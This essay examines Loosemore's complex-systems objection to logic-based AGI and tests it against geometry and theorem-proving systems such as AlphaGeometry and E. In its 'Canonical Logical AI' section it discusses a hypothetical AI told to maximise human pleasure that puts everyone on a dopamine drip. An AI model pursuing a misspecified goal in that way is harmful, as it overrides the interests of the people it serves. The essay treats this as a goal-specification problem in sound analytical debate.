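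Stephen Wolfram calls such behaviour computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where Jupiter will be in a thousand years without going through all the days in between, but no such shortcut is known for the R-pentomino. Running the pattern shows what it does, but no general method can determine whether any given Life pattern will ever die out, because a Life pattern can act as a general-purpose computer and Turing's result about programs then applies to it. Gregory Chaitin found a still more extreme case in the probability that a randomly generated program will ever stop, which is a definite number even though any given set of axioms can settle only finitely many of its binary digits.

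Loosemore was more interested in the regularities, such as gliders, which appear nowhere in the rules of Life. He held that no set of equations will ever derive all the regular forms from the rules, and he called this gap between rules and behaviour a global-local disconnect. *Reducing AGI complexity* (2007), a blog post, quotes another of his examples, a network in which each computer keeps five numbers and updates them by a bizarre rule that depends on its ten nearest neighbours. An observer might see waves in one of the numbers, and a vortex that lasts exactly twenty minutes whenever two waves collide, but no mathematician could explain why. A supercomputer that runs a well-behaved program, however large, is not complex in this sense.

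Premise 1 is true, but Life is also a good example of successful design. A glider recovers its shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so one can prove where it will be after a million steps if nothing gets in its way. Enthusiasts have built working computers out of gliders and similar parts. They found many of the parts by watching or searching, then combined them by analysis. So engineers can build predictable machines even in a world whose behaviour is unpredictable in general, provided they keep to parts they understand. Whether a mind can consist of such parts depends on premise 2.

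### Four warning signs

Loosemore's evidence for premise 2 is a kind of census. He thought that if we listed everything people have called a complex system, we would find that the parts interact in similarly tangled ways. In 2008 he named four warning signs:

- *Memory*: what a part does now depends on what happened to it earlier.
- *Development*: the parts change their character over time.
- *Identity*: the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not only on their types.
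- *Nonlinearity*: effects are not proportional to their causes.

Loosemore claimed that nobody understands any natural or engineered system whose parts interact in all four ways, but admitted that the common factor was very hard to define and that no fixed list of features always produces complexity. He argued that designs for a mind seem free of these features only while their designers avoid discussing how the system would learn. *Reducing AGI complexity* reports that Ben Goertzel, a leading AGI researcher whose own designs Loosemore criticised, agreed that complexity is "a major issue for AGI systems".

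A reader on an AGI mailing list objected that many AI programs have all four features and still work more or less as planned, and suggested Google's huge computer network as another example. According to this reader, Loosemore then limited the claim to powerful general intelligences, without saying how large a system must be before the problem appears.

The SAT solvers with clause learning described earlier are a clearer counterexample. Such a solver stores the contradictions it finds and adjusts how it chooses its next guess. It treats each clause according to that clause's own history, and one new clause can redirect the whole search. Its developers cannot predict how long it will take on a new problem, but they can prove that whenever a correctly written solver reports "unsatisfiable", no satisfying assignment exists. Designers need to derive only the properties they care about, not everything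 a system will do.

In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) asked his opponents to stop sending proofs that the core of their design was orderly. He expected the complexity to come from the parts that let a machine learn new concepts and connect them to the world. When people add these adaptive mechanisms, he wrote, the system becomes "(a) chaotic, (b) dead, or (c) complex." He challenged his opponents to show a working system that forms more and more abstract concepts, far from its original programming, without any such mechanism.

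This is a fair challenge, and no logic-based system has met it. Lenat's AM and EURISKO did form new concepts before they stalled. Loosemore warned of designs that look sound and then gradually drift "into imbecility without there being any clear reason". But Lenat explained the stall by saying that the programs had run out of heuristics. The two cases are therefore consistent with premise 2 but give it little support.

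### Epicycles and ellipses

The 2005 exchange took place on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Loosemore's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI. Yudkowsky defended a Bayesian account of ideal reasoning, in which a reasoner gives each belief a probability and revises it by the rules of probability theory. He said that, given infinite computing power, he could describe how such a reasoner would handle any subtlety of intelligence Loosemore could name.

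Loosemore compared this offer to Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets move on circles, called epicycles, that are carried by other circles. With enough epicycles an astronomer can fit almost any path, but the fit doesn't show that planets really move that way. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison was backwards. If planets really moved in ellipses and epicycles were just an easier way to calculate their paths, astronomers would need to know about the ellipses to choose good epicycles. Likewise, he argued, engineers who know what perfect reasoning is should be better at designing approximations that need less computation.

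Loosemore also argued more directly against his opponents' plan to build a machine that was Bayesian as a whole from parts that were themselves Bayesian. He said that in all the complex systems researchers had studied, the overall behaviour looked quite unlike the local mechanisms, so a machine with the same character at both levels would be an anomaly.

Logic has long had systems in which a property of the whole can be derived from a property of the parts, which Loosemore said we should not expect. Each resolution step preserves truth, so by the soundness theorem a chain of a million steps does too. Loosemore could answer, correctly, that preserving truth is a long way from intelligence. But his claim then depends on whether the rest of intelligence resembles the Game of Life or resembles proof, which we can't determine from the census.

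In the essay *Say Not "Complexity"*, which does not mention Loosemore, Yudkowsky objected more generally to using the word "complexity" as if it were an explanation. He had asked a future colleague, Marcello, how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began to say that the AI would need "complexity" for one step and more complexity for another. Yudkowsky stopped him, because the word gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. The two later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, to remind themselves that they still had work to do. Yudkowsky did accept exact notions of complexity, such as description length.

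Loosemore argued that a certain method of design will not produce intelligence, so the objection that calling intelligence complex does not explain it only partly applies to him. It does apply to his suggestion that a mind may depend on a few mechanisms that make no sense to anyone and somehow hold the rest together, since he could not describe any of them. *On Complexity Science*, a satirical dialogue, mocks the whole field on similar grounds, with a spokesperson who explains that its claims usually take the form "and therefore X is hard to predict". A theory of how minds work is weak if it contains only claims like that, but they can still be useful as a warning to engineers.

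### Why a planner surprises its programmer

Abram Demski, whose argument about guessing in mathematics came up earlier, replied to the paper in March 2008. He accepted that some systems are unpredictable in Loosemore's sense and that intelligence probably involves such unpredictability. But he thought the unpredictability came from the logical approach and was not an argument against it.

His example was a program that makes plans. Suppose it has to find the shortest round trip through 20 cities. One sentence defines the task, and an author can prove that a program that compares all the routes will find the best one. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and nobody can tell which one the program will return just by reading it. The planner is unpredictable because search is hard, even though its author derived every line by analysis.

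Demski conceded that approximations have to be judged mainly by experiment. Comparing 6 × 10¹⁶ routes would take too long, so a practical route planner might use the rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city. The definition of the task doesn't imply this rule, and programmers find out how well it usually works mainly by trying it. Demski expected a general intelligence to need approximations at every step. He concluded that analysis is the right way to define the broad problems and to build specialised programs, but that AGI in practice would need the experimental methods that Loosemore recommended.

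A commenter thought that even this conceded too much. Computer scientists have known since Turing that no general method can predict what a program will do from its text. The commenter said that programmers occasionally prove a subroutine correct but never a whole system, yet still write software that works, and saw no reason why AI programs should be different. Demski agreed about whole systems but pointed out that computer scientists prove properties of individual algorithms every day. The claim about whole systems was too strong, since researchers have proved whole compilers and operating-system kernels correct, though only with great effort.

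Loosemore replied to Demski in the comments that his argument started from the low-level mechanisms that all designs share. He had not meant to argue from the difficulty of planning or any other particular task, since that would invite the reply that planners are getting better every year. He thought some early design decisions might confine researchers to a region of possible designs that contains no human-level intelligence, and no amount of improvement would then get them out. The working designs might all include mechanisms that nobody could have deduced from what a mind has to do.

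This answer deals with the commenter better than with Demski. Ordinary programmers know what each part of their program is for, so their success is weak evidence about a system that needs parts with no intelligible purpose. However, Loosemore gave no evidence that minds need such parts, only the argument that we should expect them because other complex systems have them. Demski's version is a smaller claim with a clear reason behind it, since the hardness results for search explain why a general mind must approximate.

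### Alternatives to first-order logic

In 2013 Loosemore repeated his objection on the forum LessWrong, under a post about enabling a logical reasoner to reason about its own reliability. He wrote that the work mattered only if an AI's intelligence depends on the strength of its proof system. Most AIs capable of human-level intelligence would arguably be complex systems instead, so he thought the work had almost no importance.

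Another participant agreed that the work applied only to systems that manipulate formulas, but thought nobody understood AGI well enough to be so dismissive. This participant argued that no alternative to first-order logic yet existed for formalising and understanding general reasoning. Researchers could hope for a mathematical breakthrough that mathematicians did not expect, or build systems whose reasoning they understood only empirically, as with human brains. If those were the best other options, first-order logic had a good chance of being the right formalism. The participant also thought the case for building things we understand was much stronger than the case for imitating people.

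According to a further comment, an AI that rewrites its own code may need proofs to ensure that its goals stay the same, but it can decide whether to read a book using a rough estimate that the book will probably be useful. Its intelligence therefore need not depend on the strength of its proofs, even if its safety does.

Developers have since chosen to build systems that they understand mainly by observation. Language models reason in ways that nobody can fully explain, and Loosemore was right that general ability might not depend on a proof system. The defence of logic as a way to *understand* reasoning has lasted better. Even logical induction, which MIRI published three years later, assigned its probabilities to formulas. But the claim that there were no alternatives was an exaggeration. In his exchange with Loosemore, Yudkowsky had already relied on an alternative theory of ideal prediction,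 which starts from programs and probabilities instead of first-order formulas.

### Canonical Logical AI

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) directed the argument at a class of designs he called Canonical Logical AI. The title refers to a scenario in which programmers tell a powerful AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Loosemore thought people believed such stories because they assumed every future AI would be a Canonical Logical AI. He contrasted these designs with what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small units keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many loose constraints as possible.

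| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic units | symbols with clear meanings | units that may mean nothing individually |
| Inside each unit | no active machinery | machinery that affects how units combine |
| Thinking | truth-preserving operations on propositions | mutual adjustment under weak constraints |
| Goals | explicit statements and a calculated utility | spread over many constraints |

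The restrictions on the logical design apply only to its core, so it may still use a neural network to process images, for example. Loosemore is therefore arguing against many designs in which only the core is logical, as well as purely logical ones.

Loosemore first argued that nobody had built a Canonical Logical AI with human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, namely humans, already existed. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because in 2014 nobody had built an AGI of any kind, so the lack of examples counted equally against artificial swarm systems. It also depends on the assumption that human brains work by swarm relaxation.

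Loosemore's main objection was that the logical designs assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Once such a machine reaches a conclusion, it cannot treat contrary evidence as a sign that its own reasoning went wrong. Yet an intelligent machine would know that its abstract symbols apply only loosely to the world, that its probabilities contain errors and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. Loosemore saw this as a contradiction, and predicted that the machine would notice it and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system.

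His definition does not require the doctrine, however. Doyle's programs and Cyc both work with formulas, yet Doyle's programs could withdraw their assumptions and Cyc weighs opposing arguments. The dopamine scenario does not require infallibility either. The machine may be right that a drip maximises the quantity its programmers wrote into its goals. In that case the mistake is in the goals, and the machine has no faulty reasoning to doubt. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in passages that Loosemore quotes, writing that an instruction to do what the programmers mean is also code, which programmers can get wrong.

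### What would count as evidence

Premise 4 makes the argument hard to test. Loosemore told Demski that if he was right and researchers ignored him, they would never find clear evidence of it. They would start new approaches, get stuck and blame the difficulty of the subject. He added that exactly this had happened in AI over the previous fifty years.

The fifty years of slow progress are weak evidence for Loosemore's argument, because people who thought that AI was simply hard expected slow progress too. Suppose slow progress was certain if Loosemore was right and 80% likely if he was wrong. Someone who started out undecided should then be only about 56% confident that he was right after seeing slow progress. Loosemore said that he was arguing about risks, not certainties. That is reasonable, but it is hard to decide how much to spend avoiding a risk that nobody can measure.

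The argument makes falsifiable predictions. A general intelligence that engineers derived by analysis would refute premise 3, but none exists. If another method succeeded, it would test whether Loosemore correctly described what works, and trained neural networks now provide that test.

Neural networks fit Loosemore's argument in several ways. Engineers choose a network's layout, much of it by experiment, and a measure of success, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers. Nobody derives these numbers from the desired behaviour, and researchers can explain only a small part of what a network does by examining them. A language model meets neither of Loosemore's conditions for a logical core, since most of its individual numbers have no clear meaning and its behaviour depends on how they interact.

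He was wrong on other points. He expected that only designs close to the human mind were likely to succeed, but today's networks resemble the brain only loosely. They learn from human writing, which gives them human behaviour to imitate, but their designers did not need a theory of how people think. He also ridiculed the idea of extending a design that works in narrow circumstances. Language models began as narrow programs for predicting text, and developers made them general largely by enlarging them and adding more data and training. As the models grew, their prediction error fell so regularly that developers could forecast it for a larger model before training it. The developers found this regularity by measurement and could plan with it without deriving it from the local rules.

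Loosemore wrongly concluded that anyone looking for a missing mechanism would have to search through all possible ones, because he thought a mechanism's appearance bears no relation to what it does for the whole system. McCarthy had a similar worry about altering programs at random, but small changes can steadily improve a neural network. The training procedure doesn't have to search blindly, because it can calculate how a slight change to each number in the network would affect the error, and then change all of them a little in the direction that reduces it.

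Others have drawn stronger conclusions from complexity than Loosemore did. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence belongs to a complex system, and nobody can build a model of such a system that runs on a computer. This assumes that engineers would have to model the brain. Trained networks have acquired many human abilities without such a model, so the argument no longer gives a good reason to expect a limit. In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) suggested that systems built on the transformer, the usual design for language models, might stall or become unstable beyond some threshold of complexity. Language models have kept improving since then, with no sign of such a threshold.

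Premise 3 therefore remains unrefuted as a claim about pure analysis, but it matters less than Loosemore thought, because people who favour logic can use training too. When they train a network to guide a theorem prover, they don't have to derive the guidance from the behaviour they want. Loosemore allowed that a mind might be 99% understandable, though he doubted that anyone could build the understandable part first and add the rest later.

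## Whether a logical core with small additions could be enough

A defender of logic can accept Loosemore's view that a mind has parts nobody can analyse and still ask how many it needs. If designers can confine those parts to a few jobs, the rest can consist of formulas and inference. The best reason to think they can is that a logical core limits the harm such a part can do. Suppose a neural network suggests which inference a theorem prover should try next. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to an invalid proof, because the prover still applies only sound rules. So the designers can train, test and replace the network without understanding it or rechecking the rest of the machine.

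Adding to a logical core works when the addition guides the search. An addition that supplies premises is more dangerous, because sound rules can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion.

### The last one per cent

Loosemore thought the plan would fail even if the unanalysable parts were tiny, and he illustrated this with an invented example on an AGI mailing list. In the example, evolution built minds out of units he called concept builders, which fight one another, sleep most of the time, have babies and sometimes become obsessed with a few of their neighbours. Someone who looked inside such a mind would mostly see sensible behaviour. One unit would seem to stand for "chair" and another for "upside-down", and the birth of a new unit would look like two concepts combining. An engineer would be tempted to build a tidy version, with an exact meaning for each unit and an exact rule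 for forming new ones. But the mind in the example works because of the fighting, so the tidy version would be far less intelligent. Loosemore added that the disorder might make up only 1% of the system, while the other 99% made sense.

He thought this left a builder with three options:

1. Build the tidy version and hope that it needs nothing else.
2. Build the tidy version, then look for the missing mechanisms.
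3. Copy the human mind as closely as possible and adjust the details.

If minds are like Loosemore's example, option 1 never works. Option 2 is to add a few complex parts to a logical core. Loosemore thought this almost hopeless because the builder would have to search through all possible mechanisms. There might also be no addition that would make the logical core work. He recommended option 3.

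The example shows that a small part can be indispensable. Since Loosemore invented it, it is no evidence that real minds work this way.

### Searching with a slope

The claim about the catalogue is easier to test. A mechanism can be easy to find even if it is unintelligible. For example, a machine might have 100 switches and work only when all of them are in the right position. If a builder can find out only whether the machine works, there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings to try, about 10³⁰. If a meter shows how many switches are right, the builder can flip them one at a time and finish within about 100 trials, without knowing what any switch does.

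Gradient descent, the training procedure for neural networks described earlier, uses the network's error to measure progress. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each of the network's numbers would affect that error. It does this for all the numbers together, using about as much computation as running the network a few times. In a network of 151 million numbers, testing a change to each number separately would take 151 million runs for a single step of training.

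The method needs a measure that can detect small improvements. If an ability appeared only once the last of a hundred parts was in place, there would be no earlier gains to guide the search, and Loosemore's catalogue would be a fair description of it.

Loosemore would probably also have replied with a distinction he drew in a December 2007 exchange with Ed Porter, another member of the mailing list. He separated the mechanisms a system learns from those its designers give it. Backpropagation finds learned mechanisms, but designers still have to choose the network's layout, the learning method and the form in which the system stores knowledge, and they find out by trial and error which choices work. His example was a system that attaches to every fact a truth value and a number for how reliable that value is. If this format turns out not to work for complex facts, no later adjustment will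 save the design, and a system built on a logical core runs the same risk.

History gives him some support. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that researchers took 17 years to get from the perceptron of 1957, an early trainable network, to backpropagation, which looks obvious in hindsight. But designers don't have to repeat that search for every new system. The network of 151 million numbers is part of AlphaGeometry, a program that proves geometry theorems. Its makers took a standard transformer from a software library and used the default settings without tuning them.

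### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

AlphaGeometry is a good test of option 2 because it combines a deduction engine of a kind that had existed for decades with a trained part. Trinh, Wu and colleagues built the program mainly at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). They tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

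The engine applies rules of the form "if these statements hold, then so does that one", like the rule about brittle things that fall on hard floors. It starts from the premises and applies every rule that fits until nothing new follows. An algebraic part handles equations between angles, lengths and ratios. For example, given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it works out that a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d. The rules never create new points, and a fixed set of points allows only a finite number of facts, so the engine always stops, which a general first-order prover is not guaranteed to do. It usually finishes within seconds and takes a few minutes at most.

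Many proofs need a point that the problem does not mention. Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine deduces everything it can but does not find a proof. The language model then proposes a construction, "let D be the midpoint of BC", and the engine starts again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and the shared side AD), so the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems the two parts take turns for up to 16 rounds, and the program keeps the 512 most promising series of constructions at each round.

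The program generated all the training proofs itself. It drew nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine deduced what followed from them. For each conclusion, the program traced which premises and points the proof used. If the proof used a point that was not needed to state the premises or the conclusion, the example showed the network a useful construction. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained such a construction.

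| Configuration | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (a 2023 language model) writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine, with algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Full engine, with heuristics written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with extra points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the final training on those proofs | 23 |
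| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The network helped the engine solve 11 problems beyond the 14 it solved alone, while the heuristics added only four. The network also did better after training on proofs that needed no extra points. Trinh and colleagues suggest that good constructions depend on the particular engine that will use them, so learning what the engine can deduce helps the network choose them. If so, the addition depends partly on the core, and changing the engine may mean retraining the network.

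### Rivals without a network

These figures made the trained part look essential. Then other researchers improved the parts that needed no training.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. The method gives each point coordinates, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and uses the premises to eliminate variables from the conclusion. If the conclusion reduces to zero, the theorem is true except perhaps in degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. Trinh and colleagues had reported that the method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it on a laptop, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed, and 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. When the method failed, the laptop usually ran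 out of memory.

A year later, in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) rewrote the engine to run more than 300 times faster, extended its language and trained larger networks on about 300 million theorems. They also ran several searches in parallel and shared proved facts between them.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) also built a faster engine, but they chose the extra points without a neural network. One version of the program added points at random.

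| System | Trained network? | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method (Sinha and colleagues) | no | 15 |
| Wu's method or AlphaGeometry's engine | no | 21 |
| Wu's method or AlphaGeometry | yes | 27 |
| New engine alone (Duan and colleagues) | no | 15 |
| New engine with random points | no | 25 |
| New engine with heuristic points | no | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2's engine alone (Chervonyi and colleagues) | no | 15 |
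| AlphaGeometry2 with the original search setup | yes | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | yes | 30 |

For comparison, human gold medallists would have solved an average of 25.9 of these problems.

So blind search, which Loosemore thought hopeless, did as well as AlphaGeometry's network on this test. A rough calculation shows how. A diagram with ten points has 495 candidates for an extra point: 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point in another, and 360 places where a perpendicular from one point meets the line through two others. The program made 4,096 attempts at each problem, adding six points per attempt. If a proof needs one particular point, random choice is almost certain to find it. If it needs two, the chance is about 40%, and if it needs three, about 0.4%. With only 50 candidates, the chance of finding all three would be about 98%.

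The heuristics of Duan and colleagues make cuts of this kind. The program calculates the position of everything in an accurate diagram and looks for coincidences. For example, if the midpoint of two points falls on an existing circle, that midpoint is probably worth adding. Anyone can read these heuristics and see why they might help. The heuristics that Trinh and colleagues tested were fixed templates, so their poor result of 18 showed only that those templates were weak.

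Thirty problems are too few to rank systems that differ by two or three, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems that people had graded for difficulty. With up to 8,192 attempts per problem, random points solved 218 and the heuristics 287. Both used the same engine, so the difference is a fair measure of what the heuristics add. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but it used its own engine, which is about 20 times slower, and a much narrower search than in the original experiment. The test therefore doesn't show how well its network would do with the faster engine. On the 65 hardest problems, random points solved three and the heuristics nine, so neither is close to mastering the subject.

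Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs was wrong. In the proof's ninth step, the engine assumed without proof that three points lie on a line. The researchers suspected a programming mistake. A logical core protects a system against bad suggestions only if the engineers have programmed it correctly, which is a good reason to have a separate program check the finished proofs.

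### Four measures of "small"

An addition may be small in lines of code, in bits, in running time, or in how much ability the system loses without it. AlphaGeometry's network shows that an addition can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

The network is a small addition in lines of code. A transformer takes a few hundred lines to program, and the engine's rules, algebra and proof tracing take at least as many.

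The network's 151 million numbers take up about 300 megabytes at 16 bits each. The engine's method comes from earlier work with 75 deduction rules, which would fit on a few pages of text. Even if the whole engine took up a megabyte, the network would be about 300 times larger.

By the stricter measure of description length, however, the network may be far smaller, because the program that produced it generated its own training examples. That program is probably not much longer than the engine, and another short program can supply the random numbers it needs. But producing the network this way would take a very long time. Generating the examples alone took 100,000 processors 72 hours, or about 820 years of work for one processor.

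To solve problems, AlphaGeometry ran its network on four graphics processors per problem and its deduction engine on 10,000 ordinary processors shared among all 30 problems. A graphics processor does far more arithmetic per second than an ordinary one, so the processor counts give only a rough comparison, but deduction clearly took a large share of the computing.

The ability a system loses when a part is removed seems the most relevant measure, but it is the hardest to interpret. Without its network, AlphaGeometry solves 14 problems instead of 25. But a faster engine with randomly added points also solves 25, so the loss depends on what replaces the network. It also depends on the test. On an easier set of 231 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, and the original engine with human heuristics solved 92.2%. The losses from removing each part also don't have to sum to the total. The engine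 with GPT-4 solved 15 problems, and removing GPT-4 loses one of them, while removing the engine loses all 15. GPT-4 was far larger than AlphaGeometry's network but much less useful for this task.

Designers who start with a general model need less special training, but they add a much larger network to the logical core. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a program that solved 22 of the 30 problems after training on 100,000 examples, a thousandth as many as AlphaGeometry used. But its network has about 7 billion parameters and had already learned mathematics from other material.

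How much the network contributes to a proof also depends on how many tries it gets. AlphaGeometry2 solved 26 olympiad problems that its engine could not solve alone. When Chervonyi and colleagues allowed the network only its best suggestion, with no search, the system solved two of the 26. With 32 varied suggestions it solved nine. The rest needed the full search, so most of these successes came from combining many mediocre guesses with an engine that could identify a good one.

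### A prover that learns from its own searches

AlphaGeometry's network only proposes new points. It doesn't need to choose which inference to make next, because the engine makes every inference its rules allow. A general first-order prover cannot make every possible inference, because there can be infinitely many.

In 2019 Jan Jakubův and Josef Urban measured how much training can help such a prover. They used E, one of the leading first-order provers. E keeps a store of unprocessed clauses. It picks one, makes all the inferences between it and the clauses it has already processed, and adds the results to the store. Its success depends heavily on which clauses it picks. Jakubův and Urban trained a program on records of E's earlier searches, using the clauses that ended up in a proof as good examples and the other clauses E had picked as bad ones. They then ran E with the trained program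 guiding its choice of clauses, added the new proofs to the records and trained again.

The test problems were about 58,000 theorems from Mizar, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. E's best single strategy proved about 15,000 of them without training and about 25,000 with training in the same time per problem, a gain of 70%. Every step was still an ordinary first-order inference, so the trained part affected only which proofs E found in time.

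In one respect, this is stronger evidence for a logical core than the geometry results, because Mizar covers many branches of mathematics. But more than half of the theorems remained unproved. Each problem also came with a short list of premises that people had already found useful, so E did not face Cyc's problem of finding the relevant facts among millions.

### Logic or networks

Systems like these fit neither side of the old argument about whether AI should use logic or neural networks. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, called asking which approach is best "simply a wrong question". He thought that logical systems were bad at the approximate connections people use to form new hypotheses, and that networks were bad at organised reasoning with goals and subgoals. He wanted systems that could use several kinds of knowledge at once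 and switch to another when one got stuck. When people hear "Mary gave Jack the book", for instance, they may picture the scene, recall what usually happens when someone gives something, and guess at Mary's motives.

Minsky's view favours mixed designs, but it offers little support for the idea that small additions would be enough. He thought the brain's abilities came from thousands of different specialised systems, and that engineers should learn from biology instead of looking for a few unifying principles, as physicists do. Cyc's growing collection of special-purpose reasoners is closer to what he described than to a single logical engine with one trained part. Minsky's judgment that neural networks reason badly was about the small networks of his day and does not apply to current language models.

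In 2008, Yudkowsky also rejected the choice between logic and neural networks, but for a different reason. He argued that they are only two techniques among many, and that supporters of neural networks had presented them as the only alternative to logic so that every failure of logic would seem to support neural networks. Bayesian networks, which use probabilities to represent how facts depend on one another, belong to neither category. The same is true of a robot he had seen learn to run in about a minute. Its control system was a network of about twenty neurons, each with its own equation, and its builders understood exactly how it worked.

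The robot shows that a neural part can be a simple addition. The random points that Duan and colleagues added to their diagrams involve no neural network, but nobody could say in advance which problems they would solve. A designer should therefore judge a part by how well people understand it, whatever technique it uses.

Yudkowsky did not expect traditional logical AI to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He was also scornful of hybrids that people propose simply because a compromise sounds wise. His objection is fair against someone who recommends a mixture in the hope of getting the best of both sides, but it is weaker where someone has measured the mixture against its parts, as the geometry researchers have.

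### How far geometry is from a general mind

Geometry suits a logical core unusually well. AlphaGeometry describes every problem with nine kinds of statement, such as "these three points lie on a line" or "these two segments are equal". Each problem includes all the premises the solver needs and few that it doesn't, so Bar-Hillel's question about finding the relevant facts hardly arises. The engine's rules also contain no either-or statements, which make reasoning slow.

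Even within geometry, AlphaGeometry was limited by its language, which could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the language to cover 88%, but it still could not express inequalities, solid geometry or problems with an unspecified number of points. They split all the geometry problems from those years into 50, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. Its language could not express six of the remaining eight, and the other two needed advanced techniques that its engine lacked.

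Better additions have since overcome some of these limits. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic engine. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, including both that had called for advanced techniques. Most of the problems it missed required calculations that this type of engine cannot express. The logical core is therefore now the main obstacle in this domain, and a better network cannot remove it unless the engine's language becomes more expressive.

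Someone also has to translate each problem into formulas. People did this for AlphaGeometry. Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini, Google's general language model, which translated 33 of 44 problems correctly. *MechGeo* (2026) reports a system that translates problems into Lean, a general language for computer-checked mathematics. In one test, the system proved all 43 older IMO problems, but only after experts repaired 14 of the translations. It translated and proved a geometry problem from the 2026 contest without help. If a general language model does the translating, the additions to the core are no longer small in bits, since such a model is far larger than the engine and the network that guides it.

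The method of making training examples may not work for everyday situations either. To apply it to a new field, Trinh and colleagues need definitions of the field's objects, a way of generating random premises, an engine that deduces what follows, and a way of tracing each conclusion back to its premises. In geometry, a random triangle is as useful an example as any other, and the engine can deduce true statements about it. Random premises about mugs and kitchens would mostly describe situations that never occur, and an engine could deduce correct conclusions about them only if it already had the common knowledge that Cyc's staff spent decades writing down.

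The greatest difference between geometry and everyday reasoning is that the additions everyday reasoning needs can be false. When AlphaGeometry's network proposes a midpoint, the proposal may be useless, but it adds nothing false, because every segment has a midpoint. In McDermott's example, someone who finds an empty soda cup has to suppose that somebody drank the soda, which may be wrong. If a network supplied such guesses to a logical core as premises, the core could check only whether they were consistent with its existing premises. Sound rules would then no longer protect the system from errors made by the network, its least understood part.

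The geometry and Mizar experiments therefore support a limited version of the rebuttal. If a system already has the right premises and can check its own answers, its logical core can use complex additions that nobody needs to understand, and Loosemore's second option works. Neither experiment shows that the additions would stay small in a mind that also had to find its premises.

Systems can also succeed at olympiad problems without a logical core. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 contest by writing their proofs in ordinary language, with no formal engine. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 instead of AlphaProof for the geometry problem at the 2024 contest because AlphaProof's formal library lacked basic notions such as incircles.

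## How much information a mind must contain

AlphaGeometry solved olympiad problems with a network of about 300 megabytes and an engine that was probably far smaller. A mind that also had to find its own premises would need more information. Estimates of how much any mind must contain range from a page of code to hundreds of terabytes, mainly because they measure different things.

### The shortest program

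The usual measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. Choose a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The description length of a string of bits x is then

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x },

which is the length in bits of the shortest program q that makes U print x and stop. For an infinite sequence, q has to go on printing forever.

The digits 01 repeated a million times fill two million bits, but a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because short programs are scarce. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of n bits can have a description that saves more than 20 bits. The choice of computer makes little difference to long descriptions. A program for one universal computer will run on another if we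 add a second program that imitates the first computer, so switching computers changes K, the length of the shortest description, by at most the length of the added program.

An object's description length often doesn't match how complex it seems. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky suggests that a program for the whole universe might need only about 500 bits, if the laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper. A program for Earth alone would be much longer, because it would also have to pick out one planet from everything else.

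K ignores running time because a program's text already determines whatever it prints, so running it longer adds no information. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, holds a contest among them and prints the winner. The winner may look intricate, but its description length is no greater than the program's. A few million random changes to the organisms would raise that length sharply, since a description would then have to list the changes. A program that receives no outside input cannot raise its own description length, except by the few bits needed to state how long it has run.

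Engineers do care about time. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, discussed this in his doctoral thesis. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, observed that people would not usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run. One alternative he mentions is Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of the number of steps t:

Kt(x) = min { |q| + log₂ t : U(q) = x in t steps }.

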